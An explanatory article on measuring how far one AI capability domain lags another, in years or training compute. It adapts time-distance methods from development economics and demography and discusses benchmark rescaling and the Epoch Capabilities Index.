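# Measuring how far one AI capability domain lags another, in years or in training compute

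## What it means for one AI domain to be years or orders of magnitude behind another

A capability lag measures how far AI performance in one kind of work trails its performance in another, in years or in training computation rather than test points. If AI is two years further behind in operating a computer than in mathematics, today's best systems operate a computer about as well as the best systems of two years ago did mathematics. If the lag is 1.5 orders of magnitude, a system needs about 32 times as much training computation to reach a given level at operating a computer as to reach that level in mathematics.

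### Benchmarks, domains and frontier curves

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a benchmark as a standardised test or metric for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The score is often the percentage of tasks a system completes. A domain is a broader kind of work, such as mathematics, software or operating a computer through its screen, and several benchmarks may cover different parts of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining many tests into one scale, points out that each benchmark alone gives only a narrow picture of what AI can do.

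Scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, even within one domain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists two mathematics results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. The model scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. The model and the subject are the same, so the 59-point difference comes from the tests.

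Researchers track a domain over time with a frontier curve, which shows the best score any system has reached by each date. The curve never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. The blog post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* plots two such curves, one for models anyone can download and one for models their developers keep closed, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between them.

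Frontier curves on a single test tend to be short because benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. When a benchmark saturates, the leading models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A lag of two or three years can therefore be longer than the useful life of the test on which the leading domain set its record.

### Training compute and orders of magnitude

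Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

The number of orders of magnitude between two models is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, published in 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, from 2023, a gap of about 1.8 orders of magnitude. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1.4 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, though Epoch marks this estimate as speculative.

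A newer model can be more capable than an older one trained with more compute. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scores 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that Epoch AI fits to 41 benchmarks, while the first version of GPT-4 scores 126. Training methods had improved in the two years between the models. To account for such improvements, researchers use effective compute, which treats a more efficient algorithm as extra computation with a fixed older method.

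### A vertical gap and a time lag on the same data

The numbers in the following table are invented. Domain A might be mathematics, and domain B might be operating a computer through its screen. Scores run from 0 to 100, and we assume that a given score represents the same level of ability in both domains. Each January, a single general-purpose model holds the record in both domains, and each record score rises linearly from one January to the next.

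| January | Best score in A | Best score in B | Vertical gap (points) | Backward-looking lag (years) | log10 of training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 4 | 6 | – | 23.0 |
| 2021 | 20 | 6 | 14 | – | 23.5 |
| 2022 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 24.5 |
| 2024 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 25.0 |
| 2025 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| 2026 | 78 | 60 | 18 | 3 | 26.0 |

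The vertical gap is the difference between the two domains' scores on the same date, and the time lag is the difference between the dates at which they reach the same score. From 2023 to 2026 the vertical gap shrinks from 40 points to 18, while the time lag grows from two years to three. Domain B is therefore catching up in points but falling further behind in time. This happens because domain A slowed down as it approached the top of the scale, where a small difference in points corresponds to a long time.

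The same lag can be measured in score or in time. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and by four months. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how fast the best models' scores were rising.

### Three definitions

The simplest lag belongs to a level of performance. Let x be a score, and let t_A(x) and t_B(x) be the dates on which domains A and B first reach it. The lag at level x is

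L(x) = t_B(x) − t_A(x).

In the table, domain A reaches 40 in January 2022 and domain B in January 2024, so L(40) = 2024 − 2022 = 2 years. The lag is positive when B reaches a level after A and negative when B reaches it first. Once both domains have reached the level, later models cannot change the lag.

Often people want to know instead how far behind a domain is on a particular day. For this, write f_A(t) and f_B(t) for the best scores in the two domains at date t. The inverse function f_A⁻¹ runs the other way along A's curve, from a score to the date on which domain A stood at that score. The backward-looking lag at date t is

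L(t) = t − f_A⁻¹(f_B(t)).

In January 2026, domain B scores 60, which domain A scored in January 2023, so the lag is 2026 − 2023 = 3 years. When a score falls between two entries, its date has to be interpolated. In January 2025, domain B scores 50, halfway between domain A's 40 in January 2022 and its 60 in January 2023. Interpolation therefore dates domain A's 50 to mid-2022, which gives the 2.5-year lag in the table. Actual frontier curves rise in steps, one for each record-setting release, so the analyst has to choose a rule for dating a score that lies between two steps.

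Epoch AI uses the backward-looking lag to compare Chinese and American models. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's ECI score and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below that score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

On the day domain B first reaches a new level, its backward-looking lag equals the lag at that level. If B then stalls, the backward-looking lag grows while the lag at that level stays fixed. For example, if B made no progress in 2026, its backward-looking lag in January 2027 would be four years, while L(60) would still be three. A rising backward-looking lag may therefore simply mean that the lagging domain has had no new record-setting model for a while.

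The compute lag replaces dates with training compute. If C_A(x) and C_B(x) are the amounts of compute at which models reach level x in each domain, then

compute lag at x = log10 C_B(x) − log10 C_A(x).

In the invented series, the first model to score 60 in domain A was trained with 10^24.5 FLOP, and the first to score 60 in domain B was trained with 10^26.0 FLOP. The compute lag is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. Because one general-purpose model can take both tests, this is roughly how much further developers had to scale up before their model did B as well as an earlier model did A. It is only approximate because the 2026 model would also have had three more years of better algorithms behind it. Those improvements make the lag in raw FLOP look smaller than it would be with the methods of 2023.

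### Looking back and looking ahead

A backward-looking lag depends only on scores that models have already achieved, whereas a forward lag is a forecast of how long the lagging domain will take to reach the leading domain's present level. In the example, domain A stands at 78 in January 2026 and domain B at 60. Domain B has gained 10 points in each of the past two years, and at that pace it will need another 1.8 years to reach 78. But domain A took three years to get from 60 to 78, and if domain B slows down in the same way, it will also need three years. The table does not support one estimate over the other.

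The two lags are easy to confuse because both describe how far one domain is "behind" another today. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists the distinction among the things a plain definition of the gap hides. A forward lag can be measured only in hindsight. In the invented series, the backward-looking lag in January 2023 was two years, but the forward lag turned out to be three, because domain B didn't reach domain A's January 2023 score of 60 points until January 2026.

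The blog post *how far behind are open models* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. This gap is a backward-looking lag if it is dated to January, and a forward lag if it is dated to September, when nobody could yet have measured it. The post dates it to January because the follower has not yet crossed some of the thresholds that the leader has, so those gaps have no final length. If an analyst dated every gap from the leader's release, the data for recent months would include only the gaps that closed quickly, and the follower would seem to be catching up even if its lag had not changed.

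Forward lags are common in other fields and usually assume a pace of progress. The World Bank's *Measuring development in years* estimates that 54 countries are more than a century away from a benchmark of advanced development if they continue at their current pace. Russia and Venezuela are in that group because their earlier progress has stalled or reversed, and a recovery would shorten their forecasts.

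### Why people measure lags, and what the measure requires

Everyone already understands units of time, and they allow comparison between subjects that have no other unit in common. The World Bank economists give the example of a country 20 years behind another in health and 10 years behind in education, a comparison that would make little sense in years of life expectancy and years of schooling. The idea came from outside AI research. Sicherl (2011), in a working paper for the OECD, describes time distance as an easily understood complement to existing ways of comparing data series. Paprotny (2015), in *Measuring Central and Eastern Europe’s Socio-Economic Development Using Time Lags*, calculates that Romania was 36 years behind Norway in female life expectancy in 2012.

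A lag in time can also help people plan. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and downloadable models in cyber capabilities as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use those months to act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. To plan this, they need the forward lag, which is how long downloadable models will take to match today's closed models. A backward-looking lag is a guide to the forward lag only if downloadable models keep up their recent pace relative to closed ones.

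The main requirement for measuring a lag is a level that means the same thing in both series. A life expectancy of 78 years means the same thing in Romania and Norway, and scores are nearly as easy to compare when two groups of AI models take the same test. But two domains have different tests, and 60% on a mathematics benchmark may not be the same achievement as 60% on a computer-use benchmark. If the two scores are not equivalent, the formulas still produce a number of years, but that number has no clear meaning.

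Putting domains on similar scales is not enough to measure how far one lags another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, in units comparable to the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. However, Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and warns that the indices cannot show long-term differences in progress between domains. They are useful for comparing models with one another. For instance, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude with other language models in index points, so its finding does not mean that mathematics is some number of months behind software engineering.

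This difficulty helps explain why most published AI lags are between groups of models or countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its more recent *Open-weight models* looks at single domains but still compares groups within each. In October 2026 it put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, and in September it reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the lag between cybersecurity and furniture assembly, because downloadable models could be equally far behind in both domains while AI as a whole was much better at one of them.

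Few publications compare domains directly. One that does is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measured the length of a task by the time people need for it, and estimated the length of task that AI could complete half the time in each domain. As of March 2025, that length was about 50 times shorter for operating a computer than for the other domains. It was growing at a similar rate, and METR described computer use as about two years behind a cluster of domains that included mathematics, science questions and software. The estimate is now well over a year old and was uncertain when it was made. METR warned that results for individual benchmarks were fairly noisy. Its uncertainty was high for OSWorld, which tests computer use by screen, because it had only an overall score for each model and no second benchmark of that kind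 for comparison.

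## Time distance in development economics and demography

Economists and demographers measured lags in years long before anyone did so for AI. AI domains have different indicators, but economists and demographers compare countries on the same one, such as life expectancy, so they seldom have to ask whether a level means the same thing in both series. Most of their difficulties come from the historical data. Over a century or two, even the leading countries' curves fall during wars and rise much faster in some decades than in others. Some of these countries' records also start too late to include levels that poorer countries have only recently reached.

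Researchers seem to have arrived at the method several times. The demographer Stolnitz used it in 1955 to measure how far mortality decline in non-Western countries trailed that in Western ones. Pavle Sicherl, a Slovenian economist, proposed a general version in 1973. Paprotny credits the first proper description to a 2008 paper on technology. These literatures barely overlap. Ebeling and Peters (2025) write in *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking* that they know of no study since Stolnitz's that has used his approach, although Sicherl and Paprotny had both published lags in life expectancy.

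### Sicherl's time distance and time step

Sicherl, in *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU*, works with two measures. S-time-distance compares two series, i and j, at the same level X_L of an indicator:

S_ij(X_L) = t_i(X_L) − t_j(X_L),

where t_i(X_L) is the date on which series i reached the level. This is the lag at a level, L(x), with countries or sexes in place of AI domains. A positive value means that series i is behind. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, adds that he means lead and lag in a statistical sense only, so a positive value does not imply that series i is following the path of series j.

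S-time-step describes a single series. It is the time the series needs to rise by one unit:

S-time-step = [t(X_L + ΔX) − t(X_L)] / ΔX.

The time step is the inverse of the usual growth rate. If life expectancy rises by a quarter of a year per calendar year, the time step for one additional year of life expectancy is four years.

Sicherl takes both measures from what he calls a time matrix, a table with levels of an indicator along the top and, in the cells, the dates on which each series reached them. An ordinary table of historical data has years along the top and values in the cells. When a level falls between two annual figures, Sicherl interpolates the date. The table below shows five columns from his matrix for life expectancy at birth in the 27 countries that then made up the European Union.

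| Life expectancy (years) | 73 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU women | 1964 | 1970 | 1974 | 1979 | 1983 |
| EU men | 1997 | 2000 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Men's lag behind women (years) | 33 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Subtracting within a column gives the time distance. Women reached 77 in 1983 and men in 2010, so men were 27 years behind at that level. Subtracting along a row gives the time step, which from 76 to 77 was four years for women and three for men. The time distance changes when the two groups' time steps differ. Women took 19 years to go from 73 to 77 and men took 13, so the lag shrank by six years.

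In 2010, life expectancy in the EU was 5.9 years higher for women than for men, a difference of less than 8%. Sicherl points out that this difference may look small, but the time distance of 27 years gives a very different impression. A later paper on the method, *S-Time-Distance* (2018), puts the difference in level at under 7% and the time distance at 26 years.

The two figures describe the same data and are related by the leader's speed. EU women had taken 4.6 years on average to gain each additional year of life expectancy, and 5.9 × 4.6 is about 27. As a rule of thumb, the time lag is the vertical gap multiplied by the average time the leader took per unit of change between the two levels. A small gap in a slowly changing indicator therefore corresponds to a long lag.

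The opposite happens with indicators that change quickly. At the end of 1996, Finland had 8.8 times as many internet hosts per person as Slovenia, but Slovenia was less than three years behind. Slovenia's growth then stalled. Finland's growth also slowed, so the ratio had dropped to 8.0 by August 1999, but Sicherl calculated that the lag had grown to nearly five years. He warned that the data may have exaggerated Slovenia's slowdown.

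Sicherl also compares time distances across indicators. In 1997, Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in GDP per person and 1.6 years behind it in internet hosts. Although both distances are in years, Italy's lead in income was not necessarily eleven times as important as Slovenia's lead in internet hosts. Sicherl expects shorter distances for indicators that naturally change faster. His OECD paper, *New Understanding and Insights from Time‑Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, suggests judging the overall disparity between two series by both the time distance and the vertical gap.

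### Judging forecasts by how early or late they are

The econometricians Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon put Sicherl's idea to a different use, evaluating forecasts, in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models* (2003). They called time distance "intuitively clear, readily measurable, and in transparent units".

Forecasters usually measure errors vertically, by subtracting the forecast from the outcome at each date. The mean squared error is the average of the squares of these differences. Measured horizontally, the error is how much earlier or later the forecast reaches a given level than the outcome does.

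The vertical and horizontal measures can rank forecasts differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation is 2% from January to March and 5% from April to December. One model predicts this jump but dates it to August. It is wrong by three points in each of four months, so its mean squared error over the year is 4 × 9 / 12 = 3. Another model predicts 3.5% every month. It is always wrong by 1.5 points, so its mean squared error is 2.25. The flat forecast is better by the vertical measure, although it contains no rise. The first model is four months late by the horizontal measure, while the flat forecast has no time distance at 5% because it never reaches that level.

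In *Comparing forecasts of inflation using time distance* (2003), Granger and Jeon applied time distance to four models of American inflation. The first used past inflation alone, and the second used a leading indicator, a series that tends to move before inflation does. The third combined these two models, and the fourth modeled both series together.

### Technology usage lags

*Technology usage lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2008) measures how many years each country trails the United States in its use of a technology. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the United States last used the technology as intensively as the country does now. Using years makes it possible to compare technologies that are counted in different units, such as electricity in kilowatt-hours and telephones in number of lines.

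Paprotny cites a study which found that lags in technology usage were highly correlated with lags in income and with one another, so a country far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in others. He notes that the study looked at only a few points in time and used a single country for comparison.

The usage lag differs from the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found an average adoption lag of 47 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. An adoption lag doesn't require a leading country for comparison, and because it covers only the time until a technology arrives, it doesn't measure how far behind a country is in using it.

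### Paprotny's average over 23 countries

Paprotny compared Central and Eastern Europe with 23 rich countries from 1920 to 2012. His calculation has two steps. For an indicator that rises with development, let X_j,t be its value in country j in year t, and let X_k,s be its value in a rich country k in year s. The matching year for country k is

s̄_k = (the last year s in which X_k,s ≤ X_j,t) + 1.

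This is the year in which country k rose above the level and stayed above it. Paprotny then averages the matching years over all K rich countries and subtracts the result from the current year:

ω_j = t − (s̄_1 + s̄_2 + … + s̄_K) / K.

Male life expectancy in Poland was 72.7 years in 2012. Norway was last at or below that level in 1982, so its matching year is 1983 and Poland was 29 years behind. Poland's average lag behind all 23 rich countries was 23.1 years, so the choice of reference changes the result by almost six years. Paprotny gives each rich country equal weight because the United States and Japan have half of the group's population and would dominate a population-weighted average.

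For an indicator that falls with development, the inequality reverses. Infant mortality in Bulgaria was 14.8 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990. Iceland had been below that rate since 1966, which gives a lag of 24 years.

Poland's lag in 2012 depended heavily on the indicator. It was 23.1 years for male life expectancy, 12.6 for female life expectancy and 43 for the share of workers employed in agriculture. Countries in the region were on average 50 years behind in GDP per person, 34 in male life expectancy, 15 in infant mortality and only three in telephones, where mobile phones had cut the lag by about 20 years in five years. When lags differ this much, no single number of years summarises how far behind a country is. Contrary to what Comin and his colleagues had found, income lags were only weakly related to lags in other indicators, explaining between 5% and 43% of the variation, depending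 on the indicator. Paprotny attributes the contrast to the earlier study's far larger number of countries and limited historical analysis, and thinks the weak correlations in his own data probably reflect the influence of policy.

His results also show how a backward-looking lag changes over time. The lag grows by one year with each calendar year and shrinks by however many years of the leaders' history the follower covers in the meantime:

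change in lag = calendar years elapsed − years of the leaders' history covered.

Between 1960 and 2012, the lag in male life expectancy between the territory of the Soviet Union and the rich countries grew from 16 years to 66. Male life expectancy there in 2012 matched the rich countries' level of about 1946, only two years later than the level it had matched in 1960. From 2000 to 2012, the region's GDP per person rose from 24% to 37% of the rich countries' average, but its lag fell only from 50 years to 47. The rich countries had reached the region's 2000 level in about 1950 and its 2012 level in about 1965. Because their economies grew quickly in that period, the region's strong growth over 12 years took it through only 15 years of their history.

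Paprotny suggests using lags to set targets. He calculates that Hungary would need average growth of 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2032 to keep its income lag from growing. A Polish government strategy aimed for a life expectancy of 78 for men and 84 for women by 2030. Meeting both targets would reduce the men's lag to 19.7 years, but the women's would rise slightly, to 13 years, because Paprotny expects the rich countries to improve too.

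That calculation depends on forecasts, and so do some of the lags for 2012. To find a matching year for levels that a rich country had not yet reached, Paprotny extended its series to 2050, using United Nations projections for life expectancy and infant mortality and International Monetary Fund forecasts for GDP. He also extended the series back to 1800, sometimes by assuming that a country with missing data had moved in parallel with a neighbour. In the few cases where a level still lay outside a rich country's series, he used the first or last year of the series as the matching year. For most indicators those years are 1800 and 2050, but telephone data start in 1876 and car data in 1895.

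### A record-holder's curve with smoking deaths removed

An average over rich countries includes some that are far from the best. For life expectancy, Sicherl used the average of the world's ten best countries as a benchmark, and found EU women about eight years behind it at the end of his data. Ebeling and Peters used the single best country in each year. That benchmark changed over time, with eight countries holding the record at some point between 1950 and 2019, the period they studied.

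They also removed smoking from the reference. Smoking shortened lives even in the leading countries, at different times in different places, so the record life expectancy is an inconsistent measure of what was achievable. To estimate deaths from smoking, they started with lung cancer deaths, which indicate how heavily a population smoked in the past. They then used a statistical model to estimate the share of deaths from other causes that was due to smoking. They subtracted these deaths and recalculated life expectancy for 20 countries. The reference curves, one for women and one for men, show the highest smoking-free life expectancy in each year.

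For each country, they calculated two lags behind the same curve, one from its actual life expectancy in 2019 and the other from its smoking-free life expectancy. The difference is an estimate of how many years of lag smoking accounts for. They found the matching dates by linear interpolation between annual values, so their lags can include fractions of a year, while Paprotny's lag behind a single country is always a whole number.

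Swiss men had the highest actual life expectancy of any men in 2019, but they trailed the reference, which excludes smoking deaths, by 9.9 years. Removing smoking deaths from the Swiss figures as well reduced the lag to 4.7 years. American men were 38.4 years behind, the longest lag for either sex. Removing smoking deaths reduced this to 26.2 years, so most of the lag must have other causes. Ebeling and Peters mention drugs and obesity. For American women, the lag was 33.5 years with smoking deaths and 25.2 without.

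Between 2000 and 2019, lags in actual life expectancy fell for men in most countries. In Ireland, the men's lag fell by 10 years, to 18. With smoking deaths excluded, it fell by almost 15 years, to eight. Women's lags grew by nine to 11 years in most countries, and by 12 in the United States. If a lag grew by ten years over this period, women advanced only about nine years along the record's path in 19 calendar years.

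Women's health did not deteriorate that much. Japanese women have held the record since the mid-1980s and kept improving unusually fast, so countries with ordinary progress fell further behind. Ebeling and Peters call the choice of reference the main drawback of the method. They could just as well have removed the effects of alcohol or obesity. They also left out Hong Kong and South Korea, which have approached or overtaken the record holders, because the data did not go back far enough.

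They also use the lag to estimate that Irish men will need almost two decades to reach the record value of 2019. This assumes that Irish men improve only as fast as the record did over the same range, but the Irish figures since 2000 show that a country can improve considerably faster.

### Years along a typical path

All of these methods use the history of particular countries to date a country's level. In *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, a World Bank working paper, Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues (2026) instead use a typical path estimated from all countries with data since 1950. For each indicator, they estimate how long countries have usually taken to move from any level to any other.

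Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), in *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, illustrate this with poverty. Suppose countries typically take 10 years to cut the poverty rate from 20% to 15%. A country that does so in five years has a speed of two, and one that takes 20 years has a speed of one half. These typical times can also measure the distance between countries. If the next step, from 15% to 10%, typically took 15 years (an invented figure), a country at 20% would be 25 years of typical development behind a country at 10%. In Sicherl's terms, the distance is the sum of the typical time steps between the two levels.

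Ordinary measures of progress can rank countries differently depending on whether they count change in percentage points or in percent, because large changes are more likely at some stages of development than at others. *A New Framework for Measuring Progress* (Mahler, 2026) gives the example of India, where the share of people without any toilet fell from 33% to 20% in five years, a drop of 13 percentage points or 40%. The method addresses this problem by using the typical path to compare a country with others that were at the same stage.

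The working paper covers six indicators: extreme poverty, life expectancy, years of schooling, women's political empowerment, electricity supply and the carbon intensity of the economy. *Reproducibility package for The World Is Developing At Its Slowest Pace* (2026) shows that most of the data come from public sources such as the United Nations' population estimates. Outside researchers must get permission to use the poverty data and order the electricity data from the United Nations before they can rerun the whole analysis.

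Finland is at least 150 years of typical development ahead of the world's five least developed countries, according to World Bank economists. They also set a benchmark for advanced development at the levels countries typically show when they pass from middle to high income. As of 2023, 47 countries had reached it.

These economists calculate time distance in two ways. They base the 150 years on the typical pace since 1950, but they base the count of 54 countries more than a century from the benchmark on each country's own current pace. By the second method, a country that has stopped improving never reaches the benchmark, even if it would get there soon at the typical pace.

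Even the typical pace may not hold in future. Mahler and colleagues find that the world is now developing more slowly than at any time in the past 75 years, so a year of typical development currently takes longer than a calendar year on average. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty today, and Mahler and Wadhwa estimate that there would be 150 million fewer if progress had not slowed in the last decade. Of 20 further indicators with shorter records, only internet use, mobile subscriptions and enrolment in higher education show accelerating progress. The World Bank post *How should countries set realistic and ambitious development targets?* warns that past paths may be a poor guide where new technology speeds up progress or climate change slows it down.

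### Reversals, uneven speed and levels outside the record

The methods differ most when the data do not rise steadily.

| Method | Reference | If the reference falls | If its speed varies | If a level lies outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicherl | Any second series | One level can have several dates | The lag depends on the reference's speed, which the time step shows | Gives a minimum, such as "more than 50 years" |
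| Paprotny | 23 rich countries | Counts from the last year at or below the level | Averaging softens the swings of single countries | Uses the first or last year of the series |
| Ebeling and Peters | Best country in each year | Needs a curve that moves in one direction | Interpolates along the record's actual course | For death rates, uses open classes such as "69 years or more" |
| Mahler and colleagues | Typical path of all countries | Single reversals average out if the indicator usually improves | Counts the typical time at each stage | Path runs from the worst to the best observed level |

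The treatment of reversals can change the measured lag, as an invented example shows. Suppose that life expectancy in a leading country was 70 in 1990, 72 in 1991, 70.5 in 1992 and 73 in 1993, and has risen ever since. Another country reaches 71 in 2010. The leader first exceeded 71 in 1991, which gives a lag of 19 years. Paprotny's rule uses the year after the leader was last at or below 71, which is 1993, and gives a lag of 17 years. With linear interpolation, the leader's curve crosses 71 three times, in mid-1990, late 1991 and early 1992. Sicherl treats the time distance in such cases as a set of values. Ebeling and Peters require a monotonic reference, one that never reverses direction, to rule out more than one matching date.

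When lags are counted from the last crossing, a war or other disaster that pushes a leading country back down moves its matching year later and shortens every follower's lag, even though no follower has improved. Paprotny warns of this and sees it in his own results. The income lags of Central and Eastern Europe were back at their pre-war size by the early 1950s, partly because GDP had collapsed in many of the rich countries around 1945.

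The frontier curves that researchers use for AI never fall, so they avoid most of this trouble. A yearly record such as Ebeling and Peters's can fall if the best country has a bad year and no other country overtakes it. Frontier curves can stay flat for a while, however, and then the first and last dates at a level may be far apart.

No method fully removes the effect of uneven speed. In Ebeling and Peters's data, the smoking-free record rose by an average of 2.5 years per decade for women and 1.9 for men, so one missing year of life expectancy corresponds to a lag of about four years for women and more than five for men. Smoking took more years off men's lives than women's, and the slower rise of the male record widens that difference when it is expressed as a lag. Using a typical path greatly reduces the influence of one country's boom or slump, but the result no longer refers to dates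 in any country's history. The World Bank can place Finland 150 years of typical development ahead of the poorest countries, but this does not mean that those countries are where Finland was in the 1870s.

The method also fails for indicators with no usual direction of progress, such as forest cover. For these, Mahler and his colleagues score a country by the share of past experiences it is outperforming. Indicators that jump from year to year, such as deaths from natural disasters, are also difficult because one rare event can hide real improvement.

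When a level falls outside the historical record, the measured lag is only a lower bound. In Sicherl's data for five EU countries, including Latvia and Bulgaria, women's life expectancy was never as low as men's was in 2011. He gives the men's lag there as more than 50 years and concedes that short data series may be part of the reason. Ebeling and Peters's series begins in 1950, so no lag measured in 2019 can exceed 69 years. The lag in death rates for American men of working age reaches that limit, and the true lag could be much longer.

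Such limits are harder to notice in an average. Paprotny puts Albania's income lag in the late 1920s at almost 120 years. His data begin in 1800, so the longest lag he could have found then was just under 130 years. For many of the 23 rich countries, the matching year was probably 1800, so the figure partly reflects when the data start. Leads have the same problem. In 2012, the Czech Republic and Slovenia led the rich countries by more than 10 years in infant mortality, but a lead of that size depends on projections of when the others would catch up.

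The typical path covers every level that any country has recorded since 1950, so every country has a place on it, but it combines the experience of different countries. Only countries that became highly developed provide data on the upper part, and most of them were already past the lowest levels when the data begin. The 150 years between Finland and the least developed countries is twice the period of observation, so no country has been observed covering the whole distance at the typical pace.

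## Finding a level of performance that two domains share

AI domains have different tests, so measuring the lag between two of them requires a common scale that shows which level in one domain equals which level in the other. The scale doesn't have to show how far apart the levels within each domain are, because that distance doesn't affect the lag.

### What rescaling does to a lag

Suppose an analyst replaces every score in both domains with g(score), where g is any function that always increases. The backward-looking lag stays the same:

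g(f_A(s)) = g(f_B(t)) exactly when f_A(s) = f_B(t),

so the date s on which A stood at B's present level does not change, and neither does the lag t − s.

In the invented series for domains A and B, domain B scores 60 in January 2026, a score domain A reached in January 2023. Squaring all the scores turns both 60s into 3,600, so the lag is still three years, but the vertical gap between the domains grows from 18 points to 2,484. Interpolated dates can shift a little. Domain B's score of 50 in January 2025 gives a lag of 2.5 years on the original scale and 2.55 on the squared one, because 50 is halfway between 40 and 60 but 2,500 is less than halfway between 1,600 and 3,600.

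Vertical gaps change with the scale even when everyone takes the same test. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) gives an example with 20 black and 20 white children and a test of three skills, each harder than the one before. If every skill counts for one point, the gap between the two groups' averages is 0.73 standard deviations. Changing the skills' point values while keeping the children in the same order can produce any gap from zero to 1.20. In data on American schoolchildren, Bond and Lang found scales on which the reading gap did not grow between kindergarten and third grade, and others on which it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

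When each domain's curve has its own scale, changing one scale can change the measured lag. For example, suppose domain B's test has 100 tasks, and its designers add more that are either so easy that every model solves them or so hard that none does. The lag can then change even if domain A's test stays the same.

| Tasks added to B's test | B's score in January 2026 | Date on which A had that score | B's lag (years) |
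|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | January 2023 | 3 |
| 50 easy | 73% | September 2024 | 1.3 |
| 100 easy | 80% | Not yet | None: B is ahead |
| 100 impossible | 30% | July 2021 | 4.5 |
| 500 impossible | 10% | January 2020 | 6 |

No model has changed, and the models in domain B are still in the same order. Yet domain B can be six years behind or in the lead. With more freedom in the choice of scale, an analyst can produce almost any lag. Rescaling domain B's scores with

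h(x) = f_A(f_B⁻¹(x) − L)

gives a lag of exactly L years at every date, as long as both curves keep rising and domain A's record goes back far enough. The scores in each domain therefore contain no information about the lag until something connects the two scales.

Welfare economists have the same problem when they compare how well off different people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies assumptions about comparing welfare by how they allow each person's welfare scale to be stretched. If each scale can be stretched separately, it is meaningless to say that one person is better off than another. If all the scales must be stretched in the same way, such comparisons are meaningful, though differences in welfare still have no definite size. Hedden and Nebel (2024) extend this framework from people to the dimensions of any many-sided concept, and AI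 domains fit it well. Measuring a lag between two domains requires comparable levels, because with only comparable units an analyst could still shift one domain's whole curve up or down and change every lag.

### Percentages and human reference groups

The simplest way to match performance across two domains is to compare raw percentage scores. This works only if the two tests are equally hard at every score, which designers rarely aim for. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to nothing on a test with open answers. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also keep even a perfect model below 100%. The blog post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks, many of which may be similarly difficult. When they are, a small improvement in ability produces a large jump in score.

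Human reference groups offer a more meaningful match. An analyst can record when AI first outperforms a novice and when it first outperforms an expert in each domain, then compare the dates across domains. This assumes that novices in the two domains are at the same level, and that experts are too. That assumption is doubtful where people's skill varies much more in one domain than in the other. For example, it takes years of study for a novice to become an expert in mathematics, but most office workers can fill in an online form about as well as a specialist.

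Using groups of people as reference points provides only a few levels of performance, and none above the best people. Tasks also rank differently in difficulty for people than for AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that human ability is merely the default frame of reference, and imagines a bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious. The time people need for a task provides a finer human scale than groups do, and training compute provides a scale that doesn't involve people.

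### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A third approach is to estimate the difficulty of tests from the scores of the models that took them. Schools use a similar technique, item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α[C − D]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

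C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

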